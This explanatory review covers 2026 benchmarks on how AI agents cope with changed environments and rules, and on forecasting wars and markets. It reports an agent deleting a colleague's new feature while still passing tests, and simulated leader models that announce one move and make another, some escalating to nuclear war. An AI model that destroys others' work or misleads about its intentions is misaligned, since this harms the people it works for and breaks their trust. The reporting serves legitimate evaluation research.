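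The gains from training on altered tasks carried over only weakly to the harder tasks in TB-Lite. There, Qwen3-8B's success rate after the change was 2.7% with ordinary training and 5.0% with paired training. For the larger Qwen3-14B, paired training raised the rate from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals, but only from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. GPT-5.5 generated the changes for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned the kinds of changes it tends to produce.

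### Changes in the middle of a task

AGNI alters the environment before the agent starts, so the agent expects `nohup` to work because it normally does, not because it worked earlier on the same machine. Each task contains only one change, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how agents would cope with several changes or with very long tasks.

In many jobs, something changes after the agent has begun. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents that operate ordinary software handle this, for example when an appointment moves after the agent has read its time. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents, including newer models than those in the AGNI study. The researchers let an agent work on a programming task for a while, saved everything, and resumed from that point twice, once with a relevant change and once without.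 Because the two continuations share the same history, an agent that succeeds only without the change could evidently do the original task. There were 120 scenarios, each with nine possible points for the change.

All 17 agents did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier, fell from 67.4% to 24.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.0% to 18.3%.

These drops aren't directly comparable with AGNI's gaps, because the two continuations have different requirements. After a change, the agent may also have to preserve a colleague's new work or look up current information again. In one case, a colleague added a feature to the code while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing an issue. The agent removed the feature but still passed all 39 original tests, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted this as a success. In another case, the agent's repair passed the original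 tests but counted as a failure, partly because the agent hadn't consulted a source again after editing the code, a step not every employer would require.

Results varied greatly with the kind of change. Huang and colleagues' main score credits an agent that succeeds in both continuations or finishes before the change arrives. When a user edited the code directly, Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8%. When the change affected a tool or login session, or made earlier evidence out of date, all 17 agents scored zero. The researchers had verified that every scenario had a valid solution, but the zeros may reflect strict checks as well as difficult changes.

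Information about the change helped much less than in AGNI. For five of the agents, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then a report on the environment's current state, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. Together, these three steps raised the main score by only 6.0 to 8.7 points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Increasing the token budget from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

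One likely reason for the difference is that AGNI's agents read the note before doing any work, while these agents already had half-finished work based on the old situation. For four of the five agents, deleting the earlier conversation produced the largest gain, which suggests that outdated material in the input was hurting their performance.

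## Do agents revise what they have learned when the rules change?

An agent that tries to start a server with `nohup` is relying on a habit from training. Agents also rely on what they learn while working, such as which customers qualify for a refund. If the refund rule changes without notice, the agent has to give up a conclusion that used to be correct. Three studies from 2026 examine this problem. In one, the agent discovers a hidden rule by experiment. In another, it keeps notes over a long series of tasks. In the third, it works through successive versions of the same job.

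### A hidden rule that changes

In *AdaExploreBench*, the agent makes decisions for a simulated organisation, such as a factory or a hospital. Each case consists of eight numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule combines only three of the numbers into a score, which determines how many points each action earns. The rule may add the three numbers with different weights, require all three to meet a condition, require only one to do so, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies.

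An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule by making up as many as 16 cases of its own and seeing what all four actions would earn. Probing doesn't lower its score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes in two ways: a new number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the others reverses its effect. The agent isn't told when this happens. But its instructions warn that the rule may change and that much worse results on a batch could be a sign of it, so the test is easier than one in which the agent has no reason to expect a change.

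After the agent answers a batch, the harness deletes the cases and the chosen actions and keeps only the points. The agent's own probes stay in its input. The agent can see from the points that its results have got worse, but it usually has to probe to find out why.

In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had to schedule work orders in a factory. It could leave the sequence alone, resequence the order on the same production line, authorise overtime, or move the work elsewhere. By the end of the seventh batch, it had found all three relevant numbers. Stronger action worked better when more hours of labour remained, when a machine needed longer to recover, and when the line's output was falling. The rule then changed so that forecast machine downtime replaced recovery time, and stronger action worked better when output was rising.

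GPT-6 Sol probed again before the next batch. Two of its made-up cases were identical except that output was falling slightly in one and rising slightly in the other. Overtime earned −0.08 points with falling output and 0.12 with rising output, while resequencing, a weaker action, earned 0.67 and 0.51. The agent now had evidence that the effect of output had reversed. In the next batch, it faced a case with steeply falling output and chose the strongest action, which fits the old rule. That earned −0.33, while resequencing would have earned 0.5. When the episode ended four batches later, the agent correctly named forecast downtime as a relevant number but still had the effect of output backwards.

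The main score, called calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for good but imperfect choices. Random guessing scores 0% on average and perfect play scores 100%. In the factory case, the four actions, from weakest to strongest, were worth 0.14, 0.5, −0.31 and −0.33. If every case were like that, an agent that always took the second-best action would score about 28%, and one that always took the worst would score about −66%.

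The table gives the results for eight models over 256 episodes. The third column covers episodes in which the rule stayed the same. The fourth covers episodes in which the rule changed but the harness kept the old cases and answers in the agent's input. The researchers didn't run Gemini-3.8-Flash in these two versions.

| Model | Rule changes | Rule stays the same | Old cases kept | Different probes per episode, when the rule changes |
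|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.25% | – | – | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 5 |

Six of the models were clearly better than chance before the change. They lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and in the last two batches they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. They had only five to seven batches to recover, so some might have recovered fully with more time.

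Across six models, removing the rule change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points, and keeping the old cases raised them by 9.4. Across all seven models the researchers tested, the gains were 5.3 and 10.3 points. The gains from removing the change varied widely. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, while the weakest models gained almost nothing because they had hardly learned the original rule.

GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, which *AdaExploreBench* attributes to the model already being near its ceiling. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its loss of accuracy after the change. Another possible reason is that the model used 57 probes per episode when the rule stayed the same, down from 99, and so may have learned the rule less well.

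### Why more probing didn't help

The models that probed most generally performed better, but making a model probe more didn't improve its performance. When a further version of the test required the agent to probe before every batch, the average number of different probes rose from about 43 to 63 per episode, but the average score fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. GPT-6 Luna made three times as many probes and lost 2.8 points, while GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points.

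The researchers think the models choose uninformative probes. If an agent changes four numbers at once and the best action changes too, it can't tell which number was responsible. This explanation fits the gains from keeping the old cases, which gave agents extra evidence without requiring them to design more probes. But the study did not directly measure how informative the probes were, and the GPT-6 Sol episode shows that an agent can also fail to benefit from a well-designed pair of probes.

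Old evidence can also mislead. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse with the old cases in its input. It also cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated one from before the change. Repeating an old probe is a good way to detect a change here, because the same case always earns the same points under the same rule. A given model tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated more probes. Models that repeated more probes than others also tended to identify more of the change, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for how much each model had probed before the change. DeepSeek repeated 16 probes per episode, compared with Gemini's 10, but identified less of the change.

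In the researchers' own figures for the eight models, calibrated accuracy correlates almost equally with recognising the change (0.93) and with the number of probes (0.92). This hardly supports their further argument that a model's ability to recognise the change predicts its score better than its number of probes does.

All the models were better at detecting when a new number mattered than when a familiar one had reversed its effect. They correctly reported 33.5% of the replacements and 10.8% of the reversals. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal as correct only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change. Some reversals may also conflict with common sense, as when rising output calls for more intervention. Three people rated the plausibility of 40 episodes, and 77.5% of their ratings for the reversals were favourable, compared with 94.2%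 for the replacements.

### Keeping notes up to date

An agent in long-term use has to correct its notes as well as its next decision. ReScopeBench, a benchmark from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tests this with 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, for jobs such as booking trains, registering students for courses and closing factory orders. Each application has a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. The agent starts every task with an empty conversation but can keep notes between tasks. Some notes record where things are and how they are connected, and others record rules. The agent can't rediscover everything each time because its lookups and actions are limited.

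The 18 series contain 26 unannounced changes, each of which makes some notes wrong and leaves others correct. In the railway application, for example, new trains replace some of the existing ones, but tickets already issued remain valid.

One series involved delivering files to particular folders. GPT-5.5 had saved a note with the full details of a delivery, including the folder's identifier. Just before the seventh task, a folder with a new identifier replaced the original. GPT-5.5 used the old identifier and got an error message that the request didn't match the delivery policy, although the policy hadn't changed. With almost none of its lookup budget left, the agent saved a warning that the note might be out of date. On the ninth task it looked up both the folder and the policy, corrected the identifier, and kept the five details that were still right. It then used the corrected note for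 five later deliveries without looking anything up again.

ReScopeBench has two measures of how quickly an agent corrects its notes. Immediate updating (the paper calls it "update coverage") is the share of the required new facts that are correct in the notes after the first affected task. The recovery score depends on when the notes first contain everything required, meaning all the new facts plus the old ones that the agent had right before and that still hold:

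recovery score = 100 × (*L* − *t* + 1) ÷ *L*

Here *L* is the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the series, and *t* is the first of those tasks after which everything is correct. If there are eight tasks and the notes are complete after the third, the score is 100 × (8 − 3 + 1) ÷ 8, or 75. Completing them after the first task would score 100, completing them after the eighth would score 12.5, and never completing them would score 0. The score also depends on the number of tasks, so completing the notes after the third of only four tasks would score 50.

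The table shows results for some of the 20 models the researchers tested. Task scores run from 0 to 100, and the fourth column covers only the first task affected by each change.

| Model | Tasks without notes | Tasks with notes | First task after a change | Immediate updating | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% | 74.1 |
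| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5% | 44.9 |

Notes tripled the scores of most of these models. The models did much worse on the first task after a change than on the average task, but usually still better than they did without notes.

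No model had more than 37.63% of the required new facts in its notes after the first affected task. To exclude facts the agents had never learned, the researchers followed 487 cases in which the notes had been correct before the change. In these cases, the share of replacement facts that were correct rose from 21.47% after the first affected task to 43% after the second, 59% after the third and 64.63% after the fourth, so more than a third were still missing or wrong. The notes kept between 88% and 91% of the knowledge that was still valid, which means agents rarely erased good notes while fixing bad ones.

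The low figures after the first task are mostly because agents hadn't yet looked up the new facts, not because they couldn't record them. In the file-delivery application, the researchers checked when each agent first saw each new folder identifier, across 122 combinations of model and changed identifier. After the first affected task, the agent hadn't yet looked up the new identifier in 101 of them. By the fourth task it had done so in 118, and in 104 of these its notes were correct at the end of the task in which it first looked. Some notes later became wrong again. Qwen3.8-Max recorded some new identifiers correctly but had lost them two tasks later, and a smaller Qwen model put new identifiers in one file while leaving the old ones in another.

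An agent may have had no reason to look up a folder that its current task didn't use, so immediate updating partly measures how soon an agent's tasks involve something that has changed. The detailed check covers only one application, and the balance may differ in others.

### Starting quickly and finishing quickly

GPT-6 Astra ranked second for recovery but tenth for immediate updating, while Gemini-3.8-Flash ranked second for immediate updating and ninth for recovery. Suppose a change introduces five new facts with eight tasks left. One agent records two of the facts after the first task but doesn't have all five until after the sixth. It scores 40% for immediate updating and 37.5 for recovery. Another agent records one fact at first and the other four during the second task. It scores 20% for immediate updating and 87.5 for recovery. An employer who needs the next job done correctly might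 prefer the first agent, if the job requires only the two facts it recorded. The second agent is probably better for a long series of jobs.

The exact rankings matter less than this difference between the measures. The models ranked second to tenth for immediate updating are only about four points apart, and each model went through each series once with notes, so a repeat might well rank them differently.

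Neither measure shows whether a correction lasts. ReScopeBench followed 1,520 groups of related facts for two more tasks after the notes first became complete. In about 10% of the groups, something required was missing or wrong again by the end of at least one of the two tasks.

The benefit of a better method can also take time to appear. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that writes down rules about a game with keys and locked doors, tests them by experiment and discards those that fail. After an unannounced rule change, it did no better than the comparison agent in the first few episodes. Its lead was largest in the late episodes, after it had confirmed a replacement rule, so a test that stopped soon after the change would have missed most of the improvement.

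### When the old rule still applies

Overwriting an old rule with the new one isn't always correct. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, someone who bought a coat before the change may still have 30 days. An agent that has replaced "30" with "14" in its notes will refuse that customer a refund after day 14.

*EvoArena* tests agents on successive versions of the same job, in three parts:

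- The terminal part turns 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench into series of four or five versions. In one, the goal is always to publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch policy change.
- The software part has 50 series of changes to real code from 12 projects. After each step, the harness applies the correct change whether or not the agent found it, so earlier mistakes don't carry over.
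- The preference part has 505 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose tastes change over a long conversation. One user likes strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and then takes up gentle walks.

Eight models solved an average of 43.6% of the terminal tasks, 27.9% of the software steps and 47.3% of the preference questions, for an overall average of 39.6% across the three parts. Their average scores on whole series were lower, at 21.5%, 10.0% and 40.0% respectively. A terminal or preference series counts only if the agent gets every item right, while a software series earns credit for the steps solved before the first failure.

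The lower scores for whole series don't by themselves show a failure to adapt, because completing a series requires solving every task in it. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual terminal tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete about 10% of the five-task series (0.628 to the fifth power). It completed 31.8% of them, presumably because a model that can do one version of a job can often do the others.

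The terminal results are also weak evidence about revising old knowledge. Each version comes with its own instructions and stays fixed while the agent works, whereas changes in the other two studies are unannounced. The standard terminal agent also had no lasting memory, so it had no earlier lessons to revise.

A method called EvoMem adds a history of changes to an agent's ordinary notes. When the agent revises a note, EvoMem saves the old and new contents, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. The agent can then retrieve the earlier rule along with an explanation of when it applied. EvoMem raised the share of individual items solved by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. It helped more with whole series, adding 6.1 points in the terminal part, 2.1 in software and 3.2 in preferences. GPT-5.5's score for whole terminal series rose from 31.8% to 45.5%.

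The effect wasn't consistent. With EvoMem, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6 did slightly worse on individual software steps, and GLM-5.1 did slightly worse on the preference questions. But in tests of three models on the software part, the share of steps in which the agent broke something that used to work fell from 9.1% to 6.3% with EvoMem. The terminal part compares an agent with memory to one without, so some of the gain there may come from having any memory at all rather than from the history of changes.

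### Where the studies agree

Both *AdaExploreBench* and *ReScopeBench* find that agents retain old knowledge more reliably than they correct it. In 36.3% of the *AdaExploreBench* episodes, the agent's final description of the rule was identical to its description before the change. *EvoArena* is less direct evidence, but it gives a reason not to simply delete old knowledge.

All three also find that agents don't always use information they already have. In *EvoArena*, EvoMem's gain was larger on tasks where the agent repeated terms from the retrieved history in its later reasoning or commands. In two of the ReScopeBench applications, agents completed about 95% of requests when their notes contained everything needed and 71% when something was missing. Complete notes evidently help but don't guarantee success, and agents without them can sometimes succeed by finding the missing fact during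 the task.

Agents can also fail by checking too much. One ReScopeBench task required four corrections to medical forms, with a budget of 17 units. Each correction used two units and each lookup used five, so an agent could make at most one lookup and still finish. GPT-5.4 already had all the necessary facts in its notes, but it made three lookups and had enough units left for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections with eight units. No rule had changed yet, so relying on the notes was the right choice. After a change, doing the same could have led to four wrong entries. An agent therefore needs to judge which notes are likely to be out of date, because it can't check them all within the budget.

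The three studies use simulated or specially prepared settings, where evidence of a change is often much clearer than in ordinary work. For example, an agent in *AdaExploreBench* can be sure of a change as soon as a repeated probe earns a different number of points, but one week of lower sales at a shop doesn't prove that anything has changed.

They also differ in how far their results apply to the strongest current models. *ReScopeBench* includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. *AdaExploreBench* includes none of these, and *EvoArena* tested older models, led by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

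A formula scores the decisions in *AdaExploreBench*, and ordinary programs grade the tasks in ReScopeBench. However, GPT-6 Astra judged the notes written by ReScopeBench's agents. It was also one of the models being judged, though it didn't see which model had written which notes. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated all the judgments and agreed on about 99% of individual facts. That is good evidence of consistency, but both judges are OpenAI models and could make the same mistakes.

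None of the three studies reports a human score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) did test people, on text games with deliberately odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. The top human players scored higher than the best agent and recovered from setbacks more often. The rules of these games never change, though, so the results don't show how quickly people notice that a rule they learned no longer holds.

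## Why are geopolitics and markets harder to keep up with?

Unlike a probe in *AdaExploreBench*, the week before a war can't be repeated to see if it turns out differently. People who follow politics or markets have to learn from events as they happen. Those events are few and hard to interpret, and some of the people behind them are trying to mislead or outguess everyone else. Any learner is therefore slow to detect changes, and language models have additional difficulties.

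### Few events and late results

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents bet on English football, contrasts chess with finance. A bishop moves the same way in every game, but a share can behave differently when market conditions change. Football at least provides many similar events, with 380 matches in an English Premier League season, whereas questions about world events tend to be one-offs.

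With only one close precedent, a forecaster can't tell which of its features mattered. For example, when the United States and Israel were about to strike Iran in February 2026, the closest precedent was a single 12-day war in June 2025, in which Iran's retaliation was restrained. The 2026 fighting drew in nine countries within days.

Forecasters can't learn much from a question until it is settled, and questions about geopolitics can be hard to settle. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asked language models 42 questions about the 2026 war, including whether the US might deploy ground forces. The researchers gave each event at least a week to happen and counted it as a "no" if it hadn't happened by the time they wrote the paper in mid-March, but it could still happen in April. Another question was whether the war's overall intensity could begin to decrease, and two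 well-informed analysts might disagree about whether it had.

### How long it takes to detect a change

Rare events limit how quickly anyone can learn, even when the results are clear and prompt. Suppose border clashes have occurred in 10% of months, the rate may now have risen to 30%, and a forecaster thinks the two rates are equally likely. A month with a clash is three times as likely under the new rate, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 3. A month without a clash is slightly less likely under the new rate (70% instead of 90%), so it multiplies the odds by 7/9.

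It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds, and evidence measured in natural logarithms has a unit called the nat. If the rate really has risen, the average evidence from one month is

0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 0.154 nats

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires ln(20), or about 3 nats, of evidence. At 0.154 nats per observation, that takes about 20 observations, or 20 days if they come daily and 20 months if they come monthly.

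This is an average, and luck matters a lot. Six clashes in 20 months, the expected number, would give odds of about 22 to 1, but four would give only 1.5 to 1. A forecaster who started at odds of 20 to 1 against a change would need about 39 months to reach 20 to 1 in favour. The calculation also understates the time needed, because it assumes that the forecaster knows what the new rate would be and when the change would have happened. A more capable model working from the same monthly counts would face the same limit.

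The forecaster can, however, look for other evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports that one of the governments has ordered its patrols to shoot first. If such a report is ten times as likely when the rate of clashes has risen as when it hasn't, it multiplies the odds of a rise by ten. That is about as much evidence as 15 months of counting clashes would provide, so the forecaster needs only four or five more months on average. A language model that reads the news could therefore have a large advantage over a statistical program that uses only the counts.

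### Deliberate deception

The value of a report depends on how often similar reports are false. If governments frequently plant stories about each other's patrols, the report might be only twice as likely to appear after a real change as without one. It would then replace four or five months of counting, and 15 more months would still be needed.

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Photographs of Maduro under armed guard at an airfield spread online before the government released an official picture of him in custody. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that these were forgeries, some made with Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found signs of AI in clips that supposedly showed people celebrating in Venezuela. But the capture itself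 was real, so someone who correctly recognised the photographs as fake might have wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened.

Chatbots have a mixed record with false stories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. But several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation about fakes circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published articles about those fakes.

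Chatbots' choice of sources is another weak point. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the start-up Forum AI found that 35% of four chatbots' answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. However, Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and a chatbot can cite Chinese state media to show what China's government claims without accepting the claim.

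### Breaks in a pattern, and people who respond

A pattern can also end suddenly. Football teams tend to do better at home, and models that predict results account for this. Grady and colleagues give the example of the 2019–20 season, when home advantage weakened after the pandemic kept crowds out of stadiums. Models based on earlier seasons then overrated the home team. Years of data had made their estimates of home advantage more precise, but all of it came from matches with crowds.

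The pandemic would have happened whether or not anyone was predicting football results, but in economics and politics, a pattern can break because someone tries to use it. Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* is the classic statement of this problem. Economists were using relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these relationships come from people's decisions, which depend in part on the policies people expect, so a new policy can change the relationship used to predict its effects.

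Inflation and unemployment are the best-known example. In the United States in the 1960s, unemployment was low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. One explanation is that firms hire more when prices rise faster than workers expected, because wages lag behind. Suppose workers expect 2% inflation and the government creates 5%. Firms hire more at first, but once workers expect 5%, they ask for bigger raises and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, although higher oil prices also contributed.

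Markets have the same problem more severely, because many people are searching for patterns to profit from. Suppose a gambler knows that an event's probability has risen from 10% to 30%, while a bookmaker still offers fair odds for 10%. According to a formula that Grady and colleagues present, the gambler should bet 22% of their money each time. A win then triples the money and a loss leaves 7/9 of it, so it grows by an average of 0.154 nats per bet, or about 17%. These numbers match the border example because the gambler's profit comes from the difference between the true rate and the old one. Such profits attract other gamblers, and the bookmaker soon changes the odds. Someone who waits for 20 observations to be sure of the new rate will probably be too late to bet at the old odds.

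### Reacting too much or too little

A forecaster can react sooner by demanding less evidence, but will more often mistake random variation for a real change. Suppose a forecaster announces that border clashes have become more frequent whenever they occur in two consecutive months. If the probability of clashes in any given month has risen from 10% to 30%, the announcement takes 14 months on average. If it is still 10%, a false alarm occurs about once every nine years. Requiring three consecutive months reduces false alarms to about one every 92 years, but detecting a real change then takes more than four years on average.

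The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, gives little reward for noticing rare changes. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that the easiest geopolitical questions, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month, could have odds of 99 to 1 or more. In sport, by contrast, even the worst team in a league might beat the best one time in ten.

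Suppose a forecaster answers 100 geopolitical questions about sudden changes, and only one of the changes happens. Saying 1% every time scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, but gives no warning of the one that happened. A more alert forecaster who says 30% for that event and for ten others that don't happen, and 1% for the rest, gets a worse score of 0.014. Lowering the 30% forecasts to 10%, which is about right when one of 11 events occurs, would have scored 0.0092. Even a well-judged warning therefore improves the score by less than 0.001.

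This also explains how geopolitics can be easier to predict than sport but still hard to keep up with. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that good human forecasts beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in sport and by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions. Much of the larger improvement on Metaculus may come from questions where nothing changes.

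Human experts have trouble with this balance too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules extrapolating from the past. They were also slow to change their minds after mistakes. Many argued that they had almost been right, or had only got the timing wrong. Such excuses are easy to make when results are late and disputed, because a forecaster can say that the predicted collapse is still coming.

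Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that language models also tend to change their forecasts too little. They gave models questions from Metaculus, first without and then with a relevant news article, and compared the change in each forecast with the change in the average human forecast over the same period. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and articles, the models often moved their forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. A program also chose the article for each question, and the human forecasters may have been reacting to something other than that article.

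### What a language model takes for granted

The facts a model learns in training about who governs each country go out of date. Myanmar's military rulers formally ended the country's state of emergency on 31 July 2025. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stored knowledge of this was out of date. A model also has no access to today's date unless the harness supplies it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses questions about recurring events to infer what year a model assumes it is. For instance, a model that names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021.

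On the morning Maduro was captured, Brian Barrett, an editor at *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's reply, which Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, began "That didn't happen" and went on to blame sensational headlines and misinformation for the confusion. Perplexity also denied the capture and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

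ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff of September 2024 doesn't fully explain the error. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and money, and chatbots don't do it for every question. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer.

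The two tests of ChatGPT weren't identical, because much more had been published about the capture by 5 January. But Claude's and Google's answers suggest that enough was already available on the first morning to answer correctly. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem, but he would have seen the same result if ChatGPT had searched the web.

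The cutoff also doesn't explain why the chatbots said no instead of saying they didn't know. They probably did so because the event seemed implausible. Before 2026, a message claiming that the US had captured Venezuela's president was almost certainly false. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the event, and a user's question about it is ten times as likely if it happened. After the question, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against. If a search then finds three independent news reports, each 100 times as likely if the event happened, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour. Good evidence can therefore overcome a strong prior belief, but the model has to search for it, and the belief can make the model less likely to search.

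Search doesn't always keep an AI system's answers up to date. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* describes an informal test in which Claude, with search switched on, named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

### Following a war from the news

Li and colleagues gave five models the news directly, so the models didn't have to decide when to search. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, the models received recent articles from major news outlets. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the harness dropped the oldest ones when it became too long for the input.

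On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, news outlets were reporting both a huge American military build-up and progress in talks with Iran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight and treated the build-up mainly as pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the build-up had gone too far for diplomacy to remain the main strategy. Li and colleagues call the reports of progress "diplomatic smokescreens", though the negotiators may have been sincere.

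Each forecast's score was 1 minus the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 80% for an event that happens scores 0.8, and saying 50% every time scores 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72. They did best on the economic effects of the war, at 0.79, and scored 0.67 on both the spread of the war to other countries and political signals. It is much easier to tell how a halt in Qatar's gas production will affect prices than what a new leader under attack will do.

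The models also sometimes expected too much change. On 3 March, with nine countries involved, they all thought the war was likely to expand further. The average score on the three questions from that date was only 0.55, and Claude scored 0.35, worse than if it had said 50% every time. These scores are based on very few questions, and there are no human scores to compare them with. The scoring method also rewards overconfidence, because when an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 100%.

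Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick settlement, but by 6 March they predicted a fragile pause after several weeks and no lasting solution for months or years. The researchers asked each question separately, without showing the models their earlier answers. The shift therefore shows that the models gave different forecasts when given different news, but not whether a model would have abandoned a forecast it had already committed to.

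### Opponents who change their behaviour

In a conflict, an agent also has to keep up with its opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, each player predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both players chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first. Some games had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

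| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. They were slow to realise that it became far more aggressive when there was a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large territorial lead on turn 11, took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve, and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war.

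More observations of GPT-5.2's earlier moves wouldn't have helped, because its behaviour changed only at the end. The useful clue was the deadline, which gave a losing player little reason to hold back. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne's figures imply that GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and that another random accident turned it into war, so Gemini's forecast was fairly close to what GPT-5.2 had decided. Payne nonetheless treats the forecast as a serious failure of prediction.

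Payne reports that Claude's opponents also never adapted to a pattern in its moves, although they had a record of its earlier turns. Claude nearly always did what it announced when little was at stake, but it went further than it had said it would in 60% to 70% of its more serious moves.

Each win rate comes from only four to eight games. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain some of the reversal. The simulation made memories of most older moves fade, which may have made opponents harder to read. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English and raises the question of whether prompts in other languages might make models more restrained.

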